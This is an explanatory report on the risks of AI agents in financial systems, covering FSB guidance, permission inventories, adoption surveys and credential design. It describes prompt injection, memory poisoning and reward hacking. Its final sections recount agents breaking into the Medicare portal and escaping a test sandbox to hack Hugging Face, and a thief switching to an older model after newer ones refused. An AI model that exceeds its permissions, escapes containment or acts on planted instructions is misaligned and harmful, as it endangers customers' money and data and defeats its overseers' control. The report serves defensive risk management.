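# Risks of AI agents that act in financial systems

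## What an AI agent is and how it differs from earlier banking software

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. With its tools, an agent in a bank can log in to internal systems, read customer records, send messages and, if it has permission, move money. Financial firms use agents to look into late transfers, search for fraud and answer customers' questions. Some customers now use agents too, mostly for shopping.

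The risks come from the same abilities. An agent can get into records or accounts that nobody meant it to reach, make an unintended payment or trade, or pass private data to someone with no right to it. Banks had all three problems long before language models existed, but agents cause them in different ways.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. The glossary of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June as a draft for comment, defines agentic AI as systems "designed to autonomously perform complex and extended tasks", which often decide and act "with limited human oversight". It distinguishes them from generative AI, which produces text or images, though an agent may contain generative AI. The final report was scheduled for October, according to an FSB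 press release (2026). Because "often" and "limited" set no threshold, two banks could apply the definition in good faith to very different software.

### The working loop

A hypothetical bank runs a refund agent that handles 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day. The refunds average £40, and the agent may pay up to £500 per request without anyone's approval.

A customer writes that a shop has charged her twice for one £40 purchase. Ordinary software around the model combines the bank's standing instructions, a list of available tools, and the customer's message into a block of text. The model uses this to draft a plan to find the charges, check whether the shop has already reversed one, and refund her if it has not. It then makes a tool call, which is an agent's request for other software to do something. This call is a line of structured text requesting the account's recent transactions.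 The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the block of text. The model rereads the whole block, which now shows two charges a minute apart, and chooses the next step. A second tool call finds no reversal by the shop. A third refunds the £40. The payment system returns a reference number, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

The next customer makes the same complaint, but the search shows that one of the two charges is a temporary hold that will lapse by itself. The model explains this and pays nothing. Programmers wrote the tools, but in both cases the model chose which to use and in what order.

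The model produces a request as text, and other software carries it out or rejects it, so the model never changes the bank's ledger directly. A bank can set a hard limit in that software. If the payment software rejects any refund above £500, no wording in a customer's message will get a single refund of £600 through. An instruction telling the model to stay below £500 is much weaker, because the model will usually but not always follow it, which is not reliable enough for payments.

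Because each result feeds the next choice, mistakes can build up. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. Suppose the refund agent picks the right step 99 times in 100, independently each time, and a refund takes five steps. It gets all five right about 95% of the time, so roughly 98 of the day's 2,000 requests include at least one wrong step. Over a hundred steps, the chance of making no mistakes drops to about 37%. Real agents do better than this when the model detects a failed step from its result and tries again, and worse when one mistake leads to another.

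PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the American bank BNY at two in the morning New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the email and retrieve the records while the bank's New York staff are asleep.

### How agents act, and what memory adds

The tidiest way for an agent to connect to other software is through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Each request has named parts, such as an account, an amount and a payee, so the receiving system can check each one. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs and data.

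Other agents operate a web browser or another program's screens, clicking and typing as a person would. This works where no API exists, as is common in banking. Such an agent can do whatever the logged-in person can do, and the bank may have trouble telling the two apart. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do even more, since the code can do anything that its account on the computer allows. Agents also act through people, for example by sending an email that prompts a member of staff to release a payment, and through other agents. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, describes systems in which a master agent switches groups of others on and off, sometimes hundreds or thousands of them. An instruction may then pass through several models, each of which can garble it, before anything happens.

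Within one task, an agent's memory is the growing block of text. Some agents also store notes between tasks. The simplest kind in the classification by Quick and colleagues retains nothing and only responds to commands, while the most elaborate kind adjusts its behaviour as it works. A refund agent that has stored a note that a certain shop often charges twice will settle the next complaint about that shop faster. But if the note is false, the agent will keep making bad refunds long after the message that led to the note, and anyone who investigates one of those refunds will find nothing wrong in that day's request. An attacker can plant such a false note, which security specialists call memory poisoning.

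### The software that banks already had

Banks have used automated decisions for decades, and some of the older systems also act with no person in the way.

| System | Who chooses the steps | What counts as an instruction | What it can change | Where its limits sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Its developers: data goes in, a score comes out | Nothing it receives in use; an applicant's details are only data | Nothing directly; a lender or another program acts on the score | In the fixed form of the output and the lender's cut-off |
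| Rule-based process automation | The person who wrote the script | The script alone; incoming data fills in blanks | The records and forms that the script names | In the script and the account it runs under |
| Trading algorithm | Its developers, who fix how it turns prices into orders | Settings that traders enter; market data triggers orders | Orders, and so the firm's holdings | In caps on price, size and total position |
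| Chatbot | The customer asks and the model answers; any action follows a set path | The customer's message and the bank's standing instructions | Usually only the conversation | In the short list of set actions, if there is one |
| AI agent | The model, again after each result | Potentially any text the model reads | Whatever its tools and credentials reach | In the tools, permissions and payment caps around the model |

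The developers of an AI agent know which tools it has but cannot list the sequences in which it might use them. Trading algorithms are more predictable in this respect, because their developers know that everything they do will take the form of sending orders. Both kinds of software can act autonomously. A trading algorithm buys and sells without asking anyone, and does it faster than any agent. Quick and colleagues count trading bots as an early, simple form of automated agent because they act independently within defined boundaries.

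One difference that matters for safety is that an AI agent may act on instructions in the material it reads, whereas a typical credit-scoring model treats all its input as data. If someone types "approve this loan" into the field for an employer's name, the model treats those words as the employer's name. An agent that reads the same words in an attached letter may act on them. The credit-scoring model also gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models sample their output from a range of likely continuations. An agent can therefore respond differently to the same letter on different days, so one successful test is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a script.

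In practice, these categories overlap. The FSB reports that some chatbots already handle payments and loan requests, which puts them partway to being agents. It found little evidence that firms let generative AI trade entirely by itself, but it did find firms exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution. Such an agent could pass its instructions to a conventional algorithm that places the orders.

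Most of the risks of AI agents are larger versions of old ones. Clerks and scripts have always paid the wrong person, held wider permissions than they needed and sent files to the wrong address. Agents increase these risks because they work quickly and connect systems that used to be separate, so one bad decision about an email can lead to a payment. The FSB also expects AI to accentuate some familiar risks, and it calls a smaller group "newer", including some that are specific to agents.

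Most of the newer risks are new to software, though human clerks share some of them. Text that an agent reads as part of its work can redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. Reviewers cannot approve an agent's steps in advance, because the agent chooses them as it runs. False memories can carry an error from one customer's case into another's, and agents that deal with each other can produce results that none of their owners planned. A forged letter can mislead a clerk much as prompt injection misleads an agent, and in that respect an agent is closer to a clerk than to a script. But banks have had centuries to learn how to supervise clerks, and the agent in the invented example settles a refund every 14 seconds, faster than any clerk.

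### When a payment becomes final

A wrong step costs more if the bank cannot undo it. A payment goes through three stages. In authorisation, the payer approves the payment, and the payer's bank checks that the request is genuine and that the account holds enough money. In clearing, the banks exchange the details and work out what each owes the other. In settlement, they pay what they owe, usually by moving money between their accounts at the central bank.

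The stages can be days apart. A card purchase is authorised in seconds, but clearing and settlement commonly take a day or more, and for months afterwards the card networks' rules let the customer's bank dispute the charge and claim the money back. In Britain's Faster Payments, an instant transfer system, the recipient usually has the money within seconds, while the banks settle the net amounts among themselves later, at set times.

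Payment finality is the point after which a payment cannot be reversed without the recipient's cooperation or a legal claim. An instant transfer reaches that point almost at once. Lawyers also use the term for settlement between the banks, but for a customer or bank trying to recover money, the moment that matters is when the recipient can spend it.

Whether the invented refund agent's mistakes can be reversed therefore depends largely on where it sends the money. If it credits an account at its own bank by mistake, the bank may be able to correct the entry while the money is still there. If it sends an instant transfer to another bank, the money can be recovered only if the recipient agrees to return it or a court orders it. At 250 requests an hour and £40 each, the agent will have sent out up to £10,000 in error if staff take an hour to notice a fault. A faulty script could do the same,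 but an engineer could read the script afterwards and identify exactly which payments it got wrong, whereas someone may have to check an agent's payments one by one.

### Whose agent it is

The same technology poses different problems for a bank according to who runs it.

A bank's own agent works inside the bank's systems, whether the bank built it or bought it. The bank chooses the tools, issues the credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that systems accept as proof of identity), keeps the logs and can switch the agent off. One large international bank in the FSB's case studies runs an agent that watches for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules. Staff approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared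 with the same period a year earlier, but it is not known how much of the fall is due to the agent, because the bank was also running other AI defences.

An outside agent belongs to a customer or another company. The bank has not tested it, cannot see what the customer told it, and may not know it is dealing with an agent. The bank does control which requests it accepts and what proof it requires. The agent's developer may also add limits. Quick and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the system asked for the user's approval before purchases and was trained to refuse bank transfers. A bank can hardly rely on such limits for its security, because the developer can change them and other developers need not adopt them.

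An attacker's agent, which has no permission at all, may search a bank's software for flaws, write convincing messages to staff or try stolen passwords. The FSB warns that some advanced models can find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves, which gives a bank less time to repair a flaw once it is discovered. Attackers may also be able to redirect an agent that belongs to the bank or a customer by placing instructions in text the agent reads. The agent's requests will then arrive under valid credentials.

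### How many firms use agents

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April, put adoption of agentic AI at 52% of financial firms. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), described these firms as "already experimenting" and quoted the Centre's executive director, Bryan Zhang, as saying that agentic systems had "crossed into the mainstream". "Experimenting" is more accurate, because 29% of firms are running pilots and only 23% have gone further.

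The survey covered 628 organisations, but the 52% adoption rate is only for the 352 financial firms among them and excludes AI vendors and regulators. The financial firms included 203 fintechs, young companies built around technology, and 149 traditional institutions. Adoption was 57% among the fintechs and 45% among the traditional institutions. More than a third of the 352 firms had fewer than 50 employees, and 19 had more than 50,000. In the breakdown by type of firm, 50 fintechs and 32 traditional institutions had moved past the pilot stage, so the stronger claim is based on 82 firms worldwide.

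The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026, through partner organisations, direct approaches and LinkedIn. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, and the Centre acknowledges that those most enthusiastic about AI were probably more likely to reply. The figures are about a year old and the field changes quickly, so actual use may well be higher now.

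Two other surveys found similar rates of adoption. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports one in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agentic AI and 33% said it was running pilots. American Banker, a trade newspaper, conducted that survey for SoundHound AI, which sells such systems. A survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the Cambridge report cites, found agents in production at 21% of institutions. In all three surveys, roughly a fifth of firms were beyond the pilot stage. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three sponsors profit from the trend and respondents may have defined "agent" differently.

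*An agentic bank?*, an October feature in Risk.net (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), advised readers to take banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on the investment. Other sources also describe problems with definitions. Quick and colleagues found that firms sometimes use "agent" for advice chatbots that cannot take any action on a customer's behalf. A source in Global Finance's *AI In Finance* sees only a "fine line" between simple process automation and agentic AI. The same article's example of agentic AI is an assistant at BBVA Peru that searches product manuals and regulations to answer questions, but an assistant that only looks up information cannot misdirect a payment. Even Amazon's cloud division, which sells tools for building agents, warns of "agent washing", the relabelling of basic automation, according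 to PYMNTS's *AWS and Microsoft Present Agentic AI’s Banking Business Case*.

The 52% is therefore not the share of firms whose agents move money. A firm testing one agent on internal documents counts the same as a firm whose agents send payments. A newer British figure may come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, whose 2026 survey asked about agentic AI and closed on 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). That survey was also voluntary.

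Reports from inside the banks suggest that few agents work unsupervised. Lipsky (2026), in *Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'*, reported from an industry conference that the models are capable enough but that banks lack the platforms and governance to run them safely. *Why agentic is so hard*, by Evident, a firm that ranks banks on their use of AI, found that BNY and Capital One keep people involved at every step, even in the agentic tools they have launched. One executive told Evident that the bank's risk team was already fully occupied with stopping employees from accidentally letting AI too close to sensitive data or clients' money.

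## Listing what an agent can read, change and send

Before a bank lets an agent work on real accounts, someone has to list every source the agent can read, every system it can change and every channel through which it can send something out. Each entry also records whose credential the agent uses and whether the bank can undo what the agent does there.

Many banks keep a register of their AI systems. The FSB's June draft describes large international banks that use dedicated software for a central register, and banks with less AI that use spreadsheets. An entry may record what a system is for, who is responsible for it, what it depends on and which approvals it has. For agents, banks have added an identifier, the agent's components and guardrails, and the tools it can use. The list of tools is the most useful addition for judging possible harm, but a tool's name doesn't fully describe what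 the agent can do with it. A "refund tool" might only return a known charge to the card it came from, or it might send any amount to any account. The register therefore needs to record which details, such as the amount or the account, the agent can choose.

The list also needs to include everything the agent's credentials permit, even if the job requires much less. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. These attempts are better evidence of what agents may try than of how often they succeed. But the insurer would have learned little about either danger from a description of the agents' intended work.

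The FSB's draft guidance suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance, published on 15 October, dropped that advice, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which is a good reason to list their permissions in full. A manager who gives a clerk access to every account relies partly on the clerk's judgment about which ones to leave alone, but it is safer to assume that an agent will eventually use any permission it has.

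### An inventory for the refund agent

The hypothetical refund agent reads customers' emails, looks up accounts, issues refunds and writes replies. If it also keeps notes from one case to the next, its bank might fill in the inventory as follows.

| Entry | What the agent can do | Outsiders' part in it | Credential | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | Read every message and attachment sent to the refunds address | Anyone can write to the address | The agent's own mailbox login | Reading changes nothing, but the agent may act on what it reads |
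| Account records | Search any customer's name, address, balance and transactions | Shops and other payers write the payment descriptions | A login shared with the refunds team | Reading changes nothing |
| Refund tool | Pay up to £500 per request, into an account at this bank or another | The recipient gets the money | The agent's own payment key | Often, while the money is still at this bank; not on its own after an instant transfer |
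| Replies | Send any text to any email address | The recipient can keep or forward the text | The agent's own mailbox login | No |
| Stored notes | Write notes and read them in later cases | Claims from customers' emails can end up in the notes | The agent's own storage key | Yes, if staff find the note, but refunds based on it may be final |

Writing this list can show where the agent has more access than it needs. Staff on the refunds team need to search for any customer because they cannot know who will call next. The agent needs only the records of the customer whose email it is answering, but the shared login gives it everyone's. The shared login also makes the agent's searches look the same as the staff's in the bank's logs. The agent can also email any address, although it could do its job by replying only to the address the bank holds for the customer.

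Outsiders write parts of the account records, a problem that is easy to miss because the records seem to be the bank's own data. Someone who sends a customer a penny can usually put a short message in the payment reference, and the agent will read that message when it looks up the customer's transactions.

### Why permissions need judging together

An agent that can both read email and issue refunds lets a stranger's text reach a payment tool. Each permission is ordinary on its own. A spam filter also reads email, but it cannot pay anyone. A simple script can issue refunds without taking instructions from a customer's message.

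A bank can easily miss the risk of combining permissions if different teams approve them. The team that runs the mailbox sees a request to read messages, which looks harmless, while the payments team sees a request for a refund key with a £500 limit. Both teams may approve for good reasons without noticing that an email could now lead the agent to issue a refund.

To find such routes, a reviewer can mark every entry that takes in text from outsiders, holds private data or lets money or information leave the bank. The reviewer then traces how the agent could carry something from one marked entry to another. In the refund agent's case, a false claim in an email could lead to a payment. The agent could copy private data from the account records into a reply, perhaps to a stranger who asked for it. A claim in an email could also affect a later customer's refund through the stored notes.

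The number of combinations grows faster than the inventory. Five entries make ten pairs, and a sixth adds another five. Even a new permission with a sensible purpose can defeat a safeguard that the bank added elsewhere. Suppose the bank only lets the agent reply to customers' registered email addresses, then lets it update those addresses because some replies are bouncing. A stranger could now email the agent, persuade it to change a customer's address, and receive that customer's private data.

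The bank can often close a route without removing either permission. Suppose the refund tool accepts only the reference number of an existing charge and returns the money to the account that paid it. Someone may still persuade the agent by email to issue an undeserved refund, but the money can't go to any other account.

### Matching the FSB's risks to the inventory

The FSB's draft sets out several broad categories of risk that an agent's autonomy can create or amplify. A bank can make these more specific by identifying the entries in its inventory where each risk could occur.

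Unauthorised actions are those an agent takes without permission from the people responsible for it. The FSB notes that agents can change their own objectives in response to what they find, and that people may be unable to reverse the results. For the refund agent, the account records are the most exposed entry on the list, because the shared login gives it access to far more of them than the task requires. If the agent searches an unrelated customer's transactions, the system will accept the search even though nobody at the bank meant to allow it.

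An agent can take an erroneous action while staying within its permissions. It may mistake a temporary hold for a second charge and refund it with a tool it is allowed to use. The causes in the FSB's draft include missing information and reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving the goal. If the bank judged its refund agent by complaints closed per hour, the agent could score well by paying every claim below £500. The FSB warns that some errors appear only after an agent goes live, so an agent whose entry lists no known problems may not yet have met a case it handles wrongly.

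A data breach can occur when an agent can both read private data and send messages. This agent can read account records and reply to emails. An attacker may cause the breach, or the agent may fail to recognise that something is sensitive. For example, the agent might quote a customer's last ten transactions to show that there was no double charge. That reply might be accurate and helpful, but it would disclose far more than the customer needed, and it would go to the wrong person if someone else had sent the email.

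The FSB's next category is disruption to connected systems, which could affect every entry in the table. An agent stuck in a loop might repeat the same account search thousands of times and slow down the records system for branch staff. The refund agent has no permission to delete account records, so it could not do in that system what the life insurer's agent attempted. The FSB's category also includes unexpected interactions between agents. The table has no entry for other agents, but a customer's own agent might read and answer the refund agent's replies. The email channel would then connect the two agents without anyone at the bank having planned it.

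Inadequate oversight is most serious where an agent acts without approval and the bank cannot undo the result, as with refunds sent to other banks. The FSB considers it impractical for people to watch agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. If staff needed two minutes to check each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests, one day's checks would take nearly 67 hours, or more than eight full working days for one person. According to The Express Tribune, the final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. The inventory helps a bank decide where to put them.

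The draft also describes memory poisoning as a problem for traditional security controls. This risk belongs in the list beside the agent's stored notes. If the list left out those notes, a reviewer might think the agent started afresh with each customer.

### Deciding which uses need the closest review

A bank with hundreds of uses of AI cannot examine them all equally closely. The FSB's draft advises firms to assess each use for materiality and risk. Materiality is the importance of a use to the firm's survival, its critical operations and its ability to meet its main legal obligations, including those to customers. It depends on how critical the business line is and how much that line relies on the AI. A program that sorts documents for a bank's payments department may have low materiality, even though payments are critical, because staff could sort the documents by hand.

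Risk is the harm that using an agent could do. It often rises with the importance of the agent's work, but the FSB points out that an agent with an unimportant task may still have access to a great deal of sensitive data. For example, a bank could do without an agent that books meeting rooms for a month, but if the agent works through a senior executive's account, it may be able to read all the executive's email. A bank that ranked its agents only by the importance of their work would give this one a very light review.

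The refund agent pays out about £80,000 on an ordinary day, which is small for a large bank, and staff could take over its work, though slowly. But the bank has legal duties to customers who dispute payments, so the agent's materiality is probably moderate. Another bank might reasonably rate it low, since the FSB leaves firms to design their own frameworks. The agent's risk is high because strangers can write to it and it can send money that the bank cannot recall, and it should get a close review for that reason alone.

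The draft distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before the firm applies any controls, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. The £500 limit reduces the refund agent's residual risk but not its inherent risk. Recording both helps a manager who later wants to raise the limit see how much risk the current one removes.

These assessments go out of date because firms often try AI in less important work first, then extend it to critical operations as they gain confidence. The FSB therefore advises firms to repeat the assessment periodically and after events such as an incident or a decision to expand the AI's use. A year of good results with £40 refunds would be weak evidence that the same agent could handle disputed house purchases.

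### What an inventory can miss

An inventory covers only the agents the bank knows about. The FSB uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees adopt without authorisation or put to unapproved uses. An employee who has fallen behind on refund cases might install a browser agent and let it work in her logged-in session. The agent would have all her permissions, and the bank's logs would show only her name.

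The FSB advises firms to monitor, prevent and remedy staff use of unapproved AI tools. Some firms in its case studies restrict staff to approved tools and platforms. This can block an unapproved browser agent on a work computer, but it cannot stop an employee from photographing her screen and asking a chatbot on her phone. A bank may learn more by also asking staff which tools they use and why, but heavy penalties give them a reason to hide the answer.

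An approved agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, that do part of its task but are not listed in the inventory. The refund agent might start one to read a long bank statement attached to an email. If the software passes on all the refund agent's credentials, the sub-agent can also issue refunds, although it only needs to read one file. For this reason, the FSB's draft extends least privilege to sub-agents. Under this rule, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs.

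Some banks build agents as reusable parts and record the permitted uses and known risks of each part. The more advanced of these banks certify an agent for use within defined boundaries, so they don't have to review it again for every project. But certifying one agent to read emails and another to pay refunds does not establish that the two are safe together, so the bank still has to trace the routes through the whole chain of agents.

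The FSB warns that a supplier may replace the model behind a product without adequate notice. The refund agent's table would still be correct, but the agent might respond differently to the same email, so the bank could no longer rely on its earlier tests. Returning to the old model may be difficult or impossible. If a bank cannot control the model version itself, the draft advises it to use its contract with the supplier to secure timely information.

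A supplier may also extend what an agent can do, such as by adding a new function to a tool that the agent already uses. Suppliers of ordinary software can build AI into products that a bank bought years ago, so the bank could acquire an agent through a routine update and have no entry for it. The draft suggests that firms monitor this in critical services.

A bank can find some of these gaps by comparing the inventory with what its agents do. The FSB recommends looking for unusual patterns of tool use, such as an agent searching databases its task does not require. Every account search by the refund agent should match an open request from the account holder, and staff should investigate any that does not. The invented bank cannot make this comparison reliably until it gives the agent its own login, because the agent currently shares one with the refunds team.

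## How agents get access they should not have

People mean at least three things by "unauthorised" access, and one login can be authorised in one sense but not in another. This matters when a bank's logs show that an agent opened an account and someone has to decide whether it was allowed to.

### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

An agent may access an account without the holder's consent, as when a thief gives it a stolen password. Its access may also break the bank's terms, which often forbid customers to share a password with anyone, including software. Or the agent may do more than its user allowed, such as moving a customer's savings when she only asked it to check her balance.

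| What happens | Does the account holder consent? | Do the bank's rules allow it? | Is it within the agent's permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gives an agent her password, against the bank's terms, and it reads her balance as she asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same agent then moves her savings to an account with a better rate | To the login, but not to the transfer | No | No |
| She approves access through a data-sharing service that the bank accepts, and the agent reads her balance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
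| The invented refund agent opens the account of a customer who has not complained | No | No | Its login permits the search, but its task does not |
| A thief's agent uses a stolen password to copy a customer's statements | No | No | Yes, because the thief asked for this |

The thief's agent does exactly what the thief tells it to, so making agents better at following instructions would only help the thief. The agent that moves the savings has a valid password and its user's trust, but it causes harm by going beyond what she asked. The bank may not be able to tell the two cases apart at login, because it sees a correct password in both.

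The October 2026 reports of outside agents in American bank accounts involved more than one of these meanings. Customers had handed over their passwords, and some agents then appeared to act without a prompt, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). JPMorgan Chase told Fortune that it blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through other providers (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank therefore objects to how these agents get in, even when the customer is happy for them to see the account.

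### Shared passwords

An agent with a customer's bank password can do everything the customer can do. After the customer logs in, the bank's website gives the browser a session token, a temporary code that authenticates each later request. An agent working in that browser can use the token without seeing the password.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against automated traffic, warns against relying on proof that traffic comes from a well-known agent, because criminals can use those agents too. A bank learns more from the agent's sequence of actions. For example, an attempt to change a password is ordinary on its own but suspicious after dozens of failed logins.

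A code sent to the customer's phone is a good defence against a thief who has only her password, but it does little to keep out an agent she wants to let in, because she will probably pass on the code. The bank can ask for another code before a payment to someone new, which at least gives her a chance to notice a transfer she never requested.

Delegated access avoids most of these problems. The agent gets its own token with limited scope, and the customer doesn't share her password. A read-only token lets the agent see her data but not change anything or move money. The bank can also tell the agent's requests from hers. She can cancel the token without affecting her own login. If she had shared her password instead, she would have to change it, and anyone with a copy could get in until she did.

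### Service accounts and sub-agents

A bank's own agent often logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. These accounts tend to accumulate permissions. Developers have a reason to ask for too many, because a missing permission can stop a program from working on its first day, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble. Managers also have no obvious moment to review a program's access, as they do when an employee changes jobs or leaves.

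Unused permissions did less harm when the program was a fixed script. If an agent's usual method fails, it may look for another and use a permission that everyone had forgotten.

If the invented bank has five million customers, the refund agent's shared login opens at least 2,500 times as many records as a day's requests require. When a request arrives, the bank could instead issue a token that opens only that customer's records and expires when the case closes. If the agent then went wrong or an attacker took control of it, it could reach only the records of customers with open cases.

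Agents that nobody uses any more are also a risk, because they may still have working keys. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes computer security research, found in an April 2026 survey that most organisations had no strategy for retiring agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. About two thirds of the organisations reported a security incident related to their agents in the previous year.

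Another CSA survey put that figure at 47%, while 53% of respondents had seen agents exceed their intended scope, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*. Some respondents evidently did not count an agent exceeding its scope as a security incident. The gap between 47% and two thirds may also come from differences in wording or in who answered. Token Security backed the first survey and Zenity the second. Both are security companies, and neither survey was specifically about banks. The surveys are better evidence that the problem is common than of how often it happens in finance.

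A sub-agent that receives a copy of the main agent's token gets more permissions than it needs, and other systems cannot tell which of the two is making a request. It is safer if a handover can reduce permissions but never add them. The refund agent could give a sub-agent a token that opens one bank statement for five minutes, and the sub-agent could pass on that right or a smaller one. The log should record the customer's case at every handover, so an investigator who finds a strange search can trace it back to the request that started it.

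### A trusted program acting for a stranger

An intruder may not need his own access if a program that has access will act for him. Suppose a man emails the refund agent, pretends to be one of the bank's customers and asks what she spent last week. He cannot search the bank's records, but the agent can. The records system checks the agent's login, finds it valid and returns her transactions, and the agent emails them to him.

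Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The password check correctly verified the agent, but nothing checked the rights of the person who asked. Prompt injection can exploit the same weakness through text hidden in a document.

The bank can close this route by making each request carry two identities, the agent's and that of the person it is acting for, and allowing only what both are allowed to do. The refund agent is allowed to search five million customers' records, but a customer is allowed to see only her own, so a search on her behalf returns only hers. The bank still has to verify who she is, because if it accepts an email's sender address as proof, an attacker can forge her address and pass both checks.

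Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, also helps, but it cannot replace checking who is asking. An agent that answers customers' questions must be able to read their records, so even one with no unnecessary permissions could give a stranger a customer's record.

### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

The routes described so far use access that someone granted, but agents can also break in through a software flaw or with credentials that someone left exposed. Four incidents in 2026 illustrate this. Only one, the Binance theft, took place at a financial firm, though a fifth case in November involved three payment processors.

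On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal for figures on the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

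OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The full extent was still unclear in September, when *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might be affected.

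The portal held statistics, so the agent had no money to take. The delay in telling the agency is more worrying for a bank. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

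The second incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs appeared in May, when agents started using an internal store of software packages to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. They later exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the store and reached the internet. On the way to Hugging Face, they used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An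 unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the models trying to solve the test. Its report discusses reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes two separate ways in, so closing only one might not have kept the agents out.

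OpenAI maintains that the safeguards around its public products would have detected this behaviour as unsafe. Even if that is right, an outside company cannot choose whether an AI developer's agents reach it from a public product or a test, so it cannot rely on those safeguards. How far OpenAI's agents went is also uncertain. In September, independent researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

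In both incidents, the agents lacked the consent of the system's owner and went beyond what their operator wanted. The Medicare case is closer to what a bank might see, because the agent had an ordinary research task. An agent that a customer asks to compare mortgage rates could also be denied access and look for another way in. Neither incident shows how likely that is with the products customers use.

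### Thieves who direct agents

By contrast, the agents that a card thief used in the summer and autumn of 2026 did roughly what the thief wanted. A CSA research note from September summarised the campaign, in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Hong quotes the note's conclusion that the capability is "already commoditized", meaning cheap and widely available.

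The main account is *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), from the security company Gambit, which recovered the thief's server. One agent searched for weaknesses, a second carried out break-ins, and a third coordinated the campaign and took part in the hacking. The thief typed 1,951 short prompts over 260 sessions and left most of the work to the agents. Successful break-ins usually took less than a day.

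The victims were mostly online retailers, but they also included a large American airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company. None of the victims Gambit described was a bank, though card-issuing banks have to deal with the fraud when criminals use stolen payment cards.

Gambit estimates that the thief spent between $12,000 and $18,000 on access to models, or two to three cents for each of the 600,000 cards, not counting the thief's own time. Newer models had refused the requests, so the thief ran the coordinating agent on an older one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

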